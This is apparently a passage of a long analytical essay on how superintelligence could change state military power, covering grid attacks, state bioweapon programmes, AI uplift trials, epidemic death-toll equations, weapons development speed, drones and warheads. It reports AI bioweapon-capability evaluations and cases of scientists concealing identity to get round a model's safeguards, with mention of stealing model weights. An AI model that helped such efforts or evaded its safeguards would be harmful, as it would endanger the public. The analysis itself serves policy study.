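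A superintelligence could also interfere with repairs. The hackers who flooded phone lines and wiped computers in Ukraine did this crudely. A far more capable system might disrupt the computers that schedule crews and track spare parts, or wait until engineers had restored a site and then attack it again. It might also falsify so many readings that engineers no longer knew which equipment was safe to turn on. Disrupting repairs for days in these ways is a fairly small extrapolation from past attacks. Disrupting them for months assumes that the attacker could keep its access while engineers across the country searched for it.

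The victim would still have repair crews, spare parts and people who could operate switches by hand. Engineers could disconnect a substation from every outside network and run it locally. A superintelligence couldn't then stop them by hacking, but it might slow them down in other ways, such as by disrupting their fuel supply. Ukraine recovered quickly in 2015 partly because its engineers were still used to switching by hand. Manual operation is less reliable protection than it used to be, because newer plants have fewer staff and some equipment is hard to run without computers.

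A state at war can also destroy transformers with missiles, so a superintelligence that did the same through a network would add less to the state's capabilities than the damage suggests. It would add most where missiles can't reach, or where the government wants to avoid open war by using an attack it can deny. A combined attack might be worse than either alone, because missiles could destroy equipment that takes years to replace while code slowed the repair of everything else.

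## Engineering pathogens in a state programme

A contagious pathogen is one of the few weapons that could kill as many people as a nuclear war, because an epidemic keeps growing until something stops it. But it is a strange weapon for a government to want, because it would probably infect the government's own people.

### What a state already has

A terrorist group that wants a biological weapon usually lacks experienced staff, a suitable laboratory and enough time to fail and try again. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. A state can hire hundreds of biologists, give them secure laboratories and let them work for decades, so it doesn't need AI to teach them basic laboratory skills. It is more likely to lack people who can design a pathogen worse than the natural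 ones, because very few people, if any, can do that.

The same AI system can be more useful to a state than to a terrorist group because the state is more likely to manage production. In a hypothetical case, making a new pathogen requires success at both design and production, and AI raises the chance of a successful design from 20% to 60%. A state with an 80% chance of managing production goes from a 16% chance of overall success to 48%. A terrorist group with a 5% chance of managing production goes from 1% to 3%. AI triples the chances of both, but the state gains 32 percentage points and the group gains only two.

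The Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history, shows how far a state could get without AI. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then expanded its work on them. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* says that Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, employed 50,000 people at 52 sites and made hundreds of tons of about a dozen agents. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls the Soviet effort "unparalleled in scope and potential lethality".

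The programme is best known for an accident in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Official records list 66 deaths over six weeks and about 30 survivors, according to History.com's *Deadly anthrax poison released from Soviet bio-weapons plant* (2009). Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had heard that about 105 people died. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* adds that sheep fell ill up to thirty miles away. The government blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

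The outbreak went no further because anthrax isn't contagious. A deliberate attack could have killed many more people than the leak did, but nobody knows how well the Soviet weapons would have worked, because the Soviet Union is not known to have used them in war.

Soviet scientists also spent years trying to develop a new virus that would be more useful as a weapon than existing ones, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a book on the subject. It is unclear how far they got, but the effort suggests that design was difficult even for a state programme with tens of thousands of staff. However, they were working with the biology of the 1970s and 1980s, and a modern programme would have much better tools even without AI.

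### A trial with novices

The best experiment on whether AI helps people in a laboratory tested people with almost no experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus, working with a harmless one.

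Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference means very little, because one more success in the AI group would almost have erased it. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that AI would raise the success rate from about 19% to 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

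The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made someone about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though an increase is more likely. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with AI had got that far than of the group without it.

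The models had looked much more useful in written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), which involved no laboratory work, found that novices with AI answered biology problems about four times as accurately as novices without it. The models may have helped less in the laboratory because the work there depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Boston trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

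Bad advice from the models was another cause. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models were often wrong. Better models could fix that even if novices' manual skills did not improve, so a trial from summer 2025 may understate how much AI can help a novice now.

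The trial is a poor guide to what a state would gain. Trained staff already have the manual skills that the participants lacked, so a state has less to gain from help with basic tasks. But they are also better at asking a model the right questions and noticing when it is wrong, so they may get more from it on hard problems. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why experts working with AI have done well in other studies. They also warn that their result is not a worst-case estimate. They gave participants equipment and materials that a real group would have to get for itself, though a state would already have them.

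### Help for experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports more directly relevant tests and uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team needs to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but judges that it falls short of the higher one. The company calls the latter judgement much less clear than it was for earlier models.

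The higher threshold is the relevant one for a state, but a model can be useful without reaching it. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise in which Anthropic asked six teams to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using AI, and all six used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were generalists. Two of the teams with generalists produced better plans than any team with a plant disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

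If a working day is eight hours, the teams worked about 36 times as fast with AI. But no team worked without it, so the speed-up depends on the graders' guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken. The sample was also tiny, with three teams on each side. And the teams only wrote plans, which takes much less time than running the experiments needed to find out whether the plans work.

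Design skill can be tested more objectively. Anthropic gave its models measurements of how well various genetic sequences performed an unknown function and asked them to propose better sequences. Top US professionals in the field had been given two to three hours for the same task, and Mythos 5 matched the best of them. Anthropic describes this ability as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents, since a sequence that scores well on one measure is still far from being a working pathogen.

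In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan still had critical gaps. The model helped least with obtaining and producing an agent, for which a state already has laboratories and staff. Its other weaknesses would matter more to a state. It rarely had ideas that experts considered new, was too optimistic, and went ahead with plans after spotting flaws in them. Experienced scientists could catch many of these mistakes, but they would have to do much of the thinking themselves.

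Nobody has built any of these designs, so Anthropic says it can't directly assess whether they would work. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic again judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rarest experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that this judgement depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. Such tests are hard for outsiders to repeat.

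### Possible use by state scientists

States may already be trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the findings before publication. He called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

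Other experts are less sure. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, says it is impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to know who the scientists were, who paid them and what else they had published. Kristian Andersen, a biologist, dismissed the work as basic research. The virologist Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned against risky virus experiments, collects these reactions in *Anthropic Park 2* and objects that the users in all five cases tried to hide their identity and get round the model's safeguards.

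The secrecy is a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country, so a researcher in a country without access would have to hide even if the research was innocent. The cases also give little evidence of how much AI added to what scientists could already do. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, told reporters that in every example he had seen in them, scientists could have achieved the same result without AI, though he thinks the danger of AI discovering new strategies is "very real".

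A government that ran its own superintelligence wouldn't face a company's filters or account bans. A government without one might still get round those safeguards. Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights.

### Working viruses designed by AI

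In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect *E. coli*. The researchers built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus behind the designs. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* quotes one of the researchers, Brian Hie, saying that AI had never before successfully generated an entire genome.

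This capability has been demonstrated, and it is directly relevant to the design skill that a state might lack. About 95% of the designs didn't work, but that hardly matters when a laboratory can build hundreds of them and quickly see which ones kill bacteria in a dish.

Human pathogens would be much harder to design. The natural virus the researchers started from has only about 5,400 letters of genetic code, while the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, points out that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a laboratory must build and test rises much faster than the cost of the computing. A state could afford more of this work than a terrorist group could, but still might not be able to afford enough to produce a human pathogen.

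Researchers would also be unable to run the most important test without releasing the virus. Laboratory tests can show overnight whether a virus kills bacteria, but not how well a new one would spread through a human population or what share of people it would kill. Animals and cells in a dish are imperfect substitutes. A government could experiment on prisoners, but that still wouldn't show how the disease would travel through schools, offices and airports.

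A superintelligence might predict these things from biology alone, but it would have to understand the human immune system, human behaviour and the virus's own evolution far better than anyone does today. That is a large assumption, although the bacterial viruses make it plausible that AI will design more complicated organisms in time. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has carried out unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

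### How many people an epidemic could kill

A standard equation gives the share of a population that an unchecked epidemic would eventually infect:

*z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)*

Here *z* is that share, *R0* is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and *exp(x)* is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

Each infected person has, on average, R0 contacts that would infect anyone not already immune. If a share *z* of the population becomes infected and contacts are random, the average person is exposed in this way R0 × z times over the epidemic. The chance of never being exposed is exp(−R0 × z). Only people who are never exposed escape infection, so 1 − z must equal exp(−R0 × z).

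Since *z* is on both sides of the equation, the usual way to solve it is to try values until the sides match. With an R0 of 2, *z* is about 0.80, so about four people in five catch the disease. If 1% of those infected die, about 65 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die. The table gives the results for other values.

| R0 | Share infected | Deaths if 1% of the infected die | Deaths if 10% of the infected die |
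|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 26 million | 260 million |
| 1.5 | 58% | 48 million | 480 million |
| 2 | 80% | 65 million | 650 million |
| 3 | 94% | 77 million | 770 million |
| 5 | 99% | 81 million | 810 million |

Natural viruses show that the lower figures are possible. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, when the world had less than a quarter of today's population. A disease that killed 10% of those infected could cause more deaths than the bombs in the largest nuclear war modelled earlier, though fewer than the famine that might follow. But nobody has shown that a state could design such a disease.

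The equation leaves out almost everything people would do about an epidemic. If they stay at home, wear masks and isolate the sick, each infected person infects fewer others. If such measures hold the reproduction number at 1.2 instead of 2 from the beginning, the share infected falls from 80% to 31%, and deaths at a 1% fatality rate fall from 65 million to 26 million. If they keep the number below 1, the outbreak dies out.

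The equation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. People mostly meet their families, colleagues and neighbours, which usually makes the final share smaller. Immunity from a related disease could also reduce it. Other omissions make the estimate too low. Hospitals could run out of beds and staff, so that patients who would otherwise have recovered died. Immunity could fade, or the virus could change enough to infect people again. The equation also leaves out time, so it can't be used to predict whether a vaccine would arrive before most of the infections.

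Policy exercises use similar death tolls, which readers can easily mistake for predictions. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference ran one for senior leaders. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes the fictional outbreak, in which an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million.

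That is close to the 65 million in the table, but the match is a coincidence. In the exercise, about a tenth of the world catches the disease and 7% of those people die. In the calculation, the share of people infected is eight times as large and the fatality rate is much lower. The organisers chose their numbers to give the participants a serious problem to discuss. They concluded that an attack of this kind was plausible, but the death toll isn't evidence for that, because they invented it.

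### Why a plague is a poor military weapon

A government that released a contagious pathogen could expect it to spread to its own population. An attacking country of 340 million people would lose about 2.7 million of them in an unchecked epidemic with an R0 of 2 and a 1% fatality rate. That is comparable to losing a large city, and Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of such a loss is enough to deter an all-out war.

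According to The National Interest, a 1971 Soviet test of weaponised smallpox on an island in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a passing ship and started an outbreak that killed three people. Officials contained it by isolating people and vaccinating tens of thousands, which was possible because a smallpox vaccine already existed. A new pathogen would have no vaccine unless the attacker had made one.

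An attacker could try to vaccinate its own people first. To prevent an epidemic, it would have to protect at least 1 − 1/R0 of the population, so that each infected person infects no more than one other on average. With an R0 of 2 and a perfect vaccine, that is half the population, or 170 million people in a country of 340 million. The United States took about eight months to fully vaccinate that many people in its public campaign against COVID-19.

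Vaccinating a population secretly would be very difficult. The government might pretend that the vaccine was for influenza, but thousands of people would make and distribute it, and a foreign intelligence service would need only one dose to find out what it contained. Even if the secret held until the attack, investigators would notice that one country had unusually few cases, and its guilt would be more obvious the better it had protected its population.

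A superintelligence might design an excellent vaccine, but it couldn't vaccinate 170 million people without anyone noticing. A government could instead vaccinate only its leaders and soldiers, perhaps two million people, and leave everyone else to fall ill. Some dictators might accept that, though the army would then depend on an economy with millions of sick workers. A government that knew when the outbreak would begin could also close its borders early, as New Zealand did during COVID-19, but closing them before anyone else knew about the disease would look very suspicious.

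The virus might also evolve until the attacker's vaccine no longer worked. If it infected billions of people, each infection would give it another chance to change.

An epidemic would be too slow to disarm a nuclear rival. The rival's missiles and bombers would still work, and submarine crews already at sea might be the last to catch the disease. If the rival worked out who was responsible, it could retaliate. A contagious pathogen could therefore make a government more destructive without giving it a decisive military advantage.

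An attacker's best chance of avoiding retaliation is to avoid being identified. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name the scientist it thought responsible. In a report summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says investigators are still not fully ready to identify who is behind the next biological attack. It warns that AI could help design agents that existing attribution methods can't trace, but it also expects AI to improve those methods. Even an attacker that was never identified would still risk infection from its own pathogen.

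NTI built another exercise around a state that badly misjudges this risk. A fictional country secretly infects an enemy's cattle, intending only to hurt its farms, but the disease spreads to people and causes a pandemic that kills 120 million in 20 months. The attacker uses cyberattacks to hide what it did, which makes the response worse. The scenario shows a plausible way for an attack on farms to become a catastrophe.

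States have sometimes found these arguments persuasive. In 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme and said that the effects of biological weapons might be uncontrollable. The United States also had nuclear weapons, which made biological ones less necessary. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, and it still produced smallpox for military use. Its leaders may have thought that catching the disease would hardly matter after a nuclear war. So the danger of infection makes a state less likely to use a contagious weapon, but a state might still build one.

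#### Selective pathogens

Nobody has publicly shown that a disease can be designed to harm only one ethnic group or nation. Some people argue that AI could design one and so remove the problem. This would make biological weapons more attractive to governments, but the claim is speculative. People in any large group differ genetically from each other and share most of their variation with people elsewhere, so such a weapon would probably spare many of its intended victims and kill many other people, including some of the attacker's own citizens. The pathogen might also stop being selective as it evolved.

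A government that wanted to control how far a weapon spread could use an agent that isn't contagious, such as the anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk, but it would lose the person-to-person spread that makes an epidemic so deadly. The Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of such weapons without AI, so this is probably the area where a superintelligence would add least to a serious state programme.

Most of these objections depend on the attacker having a population to protect and territory that can be bombed in retaliation. They apply much less to a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible, and the political scientist James Fearon considers wider access to such weapons the larger danger.

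### Detection and vaccines

AI could also help countries survive an attack, whoever carried it out. In 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says the lab will use AI to help discover vaccines and medicines, and will also try to stop people from using AI to build weapons.

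Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially at first. If infections double every week, a country that discovers an outbreak three weeks earlier has an eighth as many cases to deal with. AI could look for unusual genetic material in hospital samples or sewage and flag a virus that no doctor had yet recognised. A company called Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Independent tests would have to show how often the model misses a pathogen and how often it raises a false alarm.

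Designing vaccines faster might not make them available much sooner. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of the delay came from testing it on people and building up production. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. It could help more by predicting which candidates would fail, planning smaller trials and running factories better, but people's immune systems would still take weeks to respond to a vaccine.

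An attacker also has the advantage of choosing the pathogen. It could spend years preparing one, while the defenders would begin only after people fell ill. A more capable system might let the attacker design a pathogen that existing vaccines and drugs didn't work against. Defenders with much weaker AI might take longer to understand it.

But some defences don't depend on understanding the pathogen. A good mask or hospital air filter traps particles whether or not a superintelligence designed the virus they carry. People who stay at home can't infect their colleagues. These measures could keep deaths far below the figures in the table while scientists worked on a vaccine, provided governments had bought enough equipment beforehand and nurses, farmers and power-station workers could keep working safely.

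They also depend on people's willingness to cooperate. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whom Wain-Hobson quotes, worries about the combination of AI that speeds up advanced biology, drug and vaccine supplies that rely on materials from abroad, and falling public trust in health authorities. He doesn't think the cases Anthropic reported are evidence of an imminent attack. A country could have a perfect vaccine within a week and still lose many people if it couldn't make enough, or if half the population refused it.

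## Designing and producing new weapons faster

Even if a superintelligence designed a new weapon in an afternoon, people would still have to test it and make enough of it, as they would with a new vaccine.

Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". Developing weapons takes research, and much of a researcher's work is thinking. A state that could copy an AI researcher a million times could do far more of that thinking than its rivals. It could investigate undersea sensors, interceptors and drones at the same time and build whatever worked, without having to choose a weapon in advance.

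This makes the argument hard to refute, because proving that one superweapon is impossible doesn't rule out the others. But the argument depends on how fast a state could get from an idea to a working weapon, and there is some evidence about that.

### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case for very fast progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort of AI systems, which depends on how many copies companies can run and how capable each one is, grows hundreds of times as fast. This faster growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of the world's research. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, total effort would start to grow at close to AI's rate.

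More effort doesn't produce progress in proportion, so they use a standard equation from growth economics:

*growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4*

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 68%. The 2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find, so when the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces growth about a fifth as fast.

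With these values, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to fit a century of progress into a decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year. Over the decade it grows about ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs laboratories and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by assuming that thinking and physical resources can partly replace each other, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American spending on research and development. With these weights, a thousand times as much thinking and no additional equipment would give about 126 times as much research effort (1,000^0.7). They still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

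In a footnote, however, they consider a model in which researchers have to wait for experiments that can only be done one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". A lot of weapons development involves this kind of waiting. After a failed test flight, for example, engineers can't plan the next one properly until they know what went wrong.

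Their reply about slow fields is also less convincing for weapons. They point out that average progress could be very fast even if medicine stood still, because mathematics and computer science would advance quickly. But a missile needs an engine, fuel, a casing and a guidance system, and an army can't use it until all of them are ready, so slow progress on one part can delay the whole missile.

Four OpenAI staff warn in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) that armed forces have no experience that prepares them for "a century of military science occurring every decade". They also acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science so far, and no sound way to project it.

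### From idea to use

A weapon goes through roughly six stages, and thinking takes up most of the time in only two of them.

| Stage | Mostly thinking or physical? | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the weapon should do | Thinking | Officials have to agree |
| Design | Thinking | New materials need measuring |
| Testing | Physical | Prototypes, test ranges and repeats after failures |
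| Production | Physical | Factories, tools and raw materials |
| Training | Both | Crews need practice, unless the weapon operates itself |
| Use | Both | Transport, fuel and replacements |

If AI speeds up only the thinking, the physical work soon takes up most of the remaining time. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

*speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)*

Here *f* is the share of the programme's time spent on thinking, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that part. With illustrative values of 60% for *f* and 100 for *s*, the overall speedup is 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5 times. If better simulation also halves the time spent on physical work, the speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.006), or about 4.9 times.

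In June 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. The table applies the formula to a programme of that length. Nobody has measured what share of such programmes is thinking, so all three values for that share are invented.

| Share that is thinking | Speed-up with AI thinking 100 times faster | Speed-up if simulation also halves the physical part | Time needed instead of 12 years |
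|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8.4 or 4.2 years |
| 60% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 or 2.5 years |
| 90% | 9.2 | 17 | 1.3 or 0.7 years |

If thinking takes up 60% of a weapons programme's time, an AI that did all of it instantly would make the programme only 2.5 times faster. Without help from simulation, an AI that did the thinking 100 times faster would make the programme ten times faster only if thinking took up about 91% of the time.

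In the formula, each programme needs a fixed amount of physical work, however clever the designers are, whereas in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. If thinking is 70% of the work, the formula limits the speed-up to a factor of 3.3, while their model sets no limit. The truth is probably in between, because a good simulation can replace many wind-tunnel tests but can't replace the factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 70% is a share of spending, not of time, and it includes the wages of technicians who build and test things.

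The formula assumes that the stages follow one another, but real programmes overlap them. A government in a hurry could also skip tests, accept more failures, or cut the years that programmes lose to budget disputes and paperwork. Fear of a rival's superintelligence might persuade officials to do these things, though none of them requires a superintelligence.

Software is the main exception to the physical limit. A state that already has a million drones could give them all better navigation without building anything, so *f* would be close to 1. The first military gains from a superintelligence would therefore probably come from better software for weapons the state already owns.

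### How weapons laboratories and defence ministries use AI

American nuclear weapons laboratories already use commercial AI models. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that three weapons laboratories share. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that researchers were using the machine to study how plutonium ages. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* says the company will review uses in nuclear security selectively, with advice from its own researchers who hold security clearances.

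The best-documented result is Aires Tide, an 11-foot test vehicle. According to Sandia Lab News, it measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, announced it in June. NNSA (2026) says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Aerospace Testing International reports that it took five months instead of about two years, which would be about five times faster.

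Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, explains the process in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. Engineers gave the AI model their requirements, and it produced thousands of possible designs. Simulations on another supercomputer narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design together, and people made the final choice. A large 3D printer made the sections of the body all at once, nested inside each other.

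This shows that AI can help shorten both design and production, though some of the gain came from the printer. It is also an easy case, because the vehicle contains no nuclear explosive and, in the two tests that NNSA describes, it fell from 32,000 feet, which is much less demanding than re-entering the atmosphere from space. Williams says that Aires Tide is not a weapon and that thermonuclear warheads take years to develop, but he wants to produce new nuclear weapons much faster, including types not in present plans.

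Getting the AI into a secure laboratory takes time too. Williams writes that a company team spent most of a year installing its model on Venado. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he says the government can no longer have five-to-seven-year procurement cycles because it couldn't keep up with industry.

Defence ministries have so far bought AI mostly for ordinary work. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a site where its staff can use commercial models for tasks such as research and drafting documents. In China, Reuters found military tenders that mentioned the AI company DeepSeek. It also reported that researchers in Xi'an claimed their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48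 hours for human planners. That would be 3,600 times faster, but planning, unlike producing weapons, is nearly all thinking. The claim also doesn't show that the plans were good.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared an organisation that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

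### Drone swarms

Small drones are probably the easiest weapon to build up quickly. They are cheap and need little testing, and soldiers in Ukraine can try a new version within weeks. Training would hardly slow the buildup, because an AI that can fly one drone can also fly a million.

The remaining step is production. Ukrainian officials put their country's output at about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and it was roughly 4 million in 2025. The US Army was buying only about 50,000 a year when it announced in November 2025 that it wanted at least a million within two or three years. Both countries rely on suppliers, many of them Chinese, for motors, magnets and batteries. A superintelligence might design a motor that needs fewer scarce materials, but somebody would still have to make it in large numbers.

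MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about much smaller drones that could carry explosives, poison or pathogens. They calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so a state might build them quickly and secretly. The calculation shows that the drones would be easy to store, but not that they could be made quickly. At Ukraine's 2025 rate, making 8.2 billion drones would take about 2,000 years. Tiny drones might be much quicker to make than the ones Ukraine builds, but nobody has a factory for lethal ones. Today's insect-sized robots can barely fly on their own power, let alone carry a weapon across a city and find a particular person. It is therefore an assumption that a state could build such a swarm, whereas using AI to guide large numbers of ordinary drones is a fairly small step from current technology.

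### Missile defence and nuclear warheads

Dan Hendrycks told The Washington Times that a new anti-missile system is one example of an advance that could upset the military balance. Past experience suggests that the hardware would be slow to develop and build, and whether it could stop a nuclear attack is a separate question.

The American THAAD system, which shoots down missiles near the end of their flight, took about 16 years to go from a development contract in 1992 to its first operational battery in 2008. Its first six attempts to hit a target failed. Many of the failures came from badly made parts, which even a brilliant designer can't prevent without also controlling how the parts are made. AI could help by inspecting parts and looking for problems in test data, but engineers would still have to fly the missile to find out what they had missed.

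Production can be slow even after the design is finished. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025. In January 2026, it signed a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to raise production to 2,000 a year. More research would do little to speed up that increase unless it led to a simpler interceptor or a better way of making the current one.

The US Missile Defense Agency has a research programme that uses AI and 3D printing, with $42.1 million in the 2026 budget, according to 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle*. By comparison, the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives cost estimates of $185 billion to $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Most of that money would have to be spent on building and launching hardware.

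Nuclear warheads also take a long time to develop and produce, even for a country that has made tens of thousands of them. Full engineering work on the B61-12, an updated version of an old bomb, began in 2012, and the first one came off the production line in November 2021. The next version, the B61-13, took about 19 months from its announcement to the first bomb because it reused much of the existing work. NNSA expects to produce the first W93, a newer submarine warhead, in the mid-2030s.

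Physical work mattered even more in the Manhattan Project. More than 90% of its budget went on building plants and producing nuclear material, and less than 10% on developing and making the bombs. A state with no nuclear material would face much the same problem today. The United States has thousands of old plutonium cores in storage, so it could build some new designs sooner, but it has struggled to restart large-scale production of new cores.

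Better design may not make warheads much more powerful for their weight. Designers generally put the practical limit for a thermonuclear weapon at about six kilotons of explosive power per kilogram, and an American bomb of the early 1960s came close to it. Aschenbrenner's thousandfold increase in destructive power would therefore need either many more bombs or a physical process that nobody has turned into a weapon. AI might instead help make warheads smaller, cheaper or more precise, which could make officials more willing to use them.

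### Opponents who adapt

Even a weapon developed quickly may not stay effective for long. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) accepts that AGI would give a country real military advantages but thinks people overestimate them, partly because skilled opponents make themselves hard to predict.

Suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker who can use only one pass will find it unguarded half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. Real generals rarely toss coins, but they do hide and vary their plans. Weisiger's own example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which relied on a deception and would have gone badly wrong if the French and British had recognized it sooner. He thinks an AGI could find the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still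 fail.

This works only if the two sides have roughly comparable forces. An attacker strong enough to use both passes doesn't need to predict the coin flip. A superintelligence that gave its owner much better weapons would therefore be more dangerous than one that was only good at predicting an opponent's choices.

Weisiger answers that defenders adapt to new weapons. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming and put up nets. Some units then switched to drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. Neither side kept a large advantage for long.

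But Ukraine and Russia have fairly similar technology and often buy the same parts. If one side were decades ahead, the other might not understand the weapons used against it, or might understand them but be unable to make a countermeasure. Weisiger agrees that the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't would grow. His argument is therefore much more reassuring for China, say, than for a country with an old-fashioned army and no nuclear weapons. He adds that advanced AI could make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack.

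He also argues that modern armies have so much firepower that no system lasts long, so an army is limited by how fast it can replace its losses. An army that lost 10,000 drones a day would need 3.65 million a year, nearly all of Ukraine's 2025 output. Expensive weapons are used up quickly too. *Ursa Major, AFRL Show AM's Role in Future Deterrence*, an article in the 3D-printing trade press, reports that the United States used $5.6 billion worth of munitions in the first 48 hours of its strikes on Iran.

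### Factories that build factories

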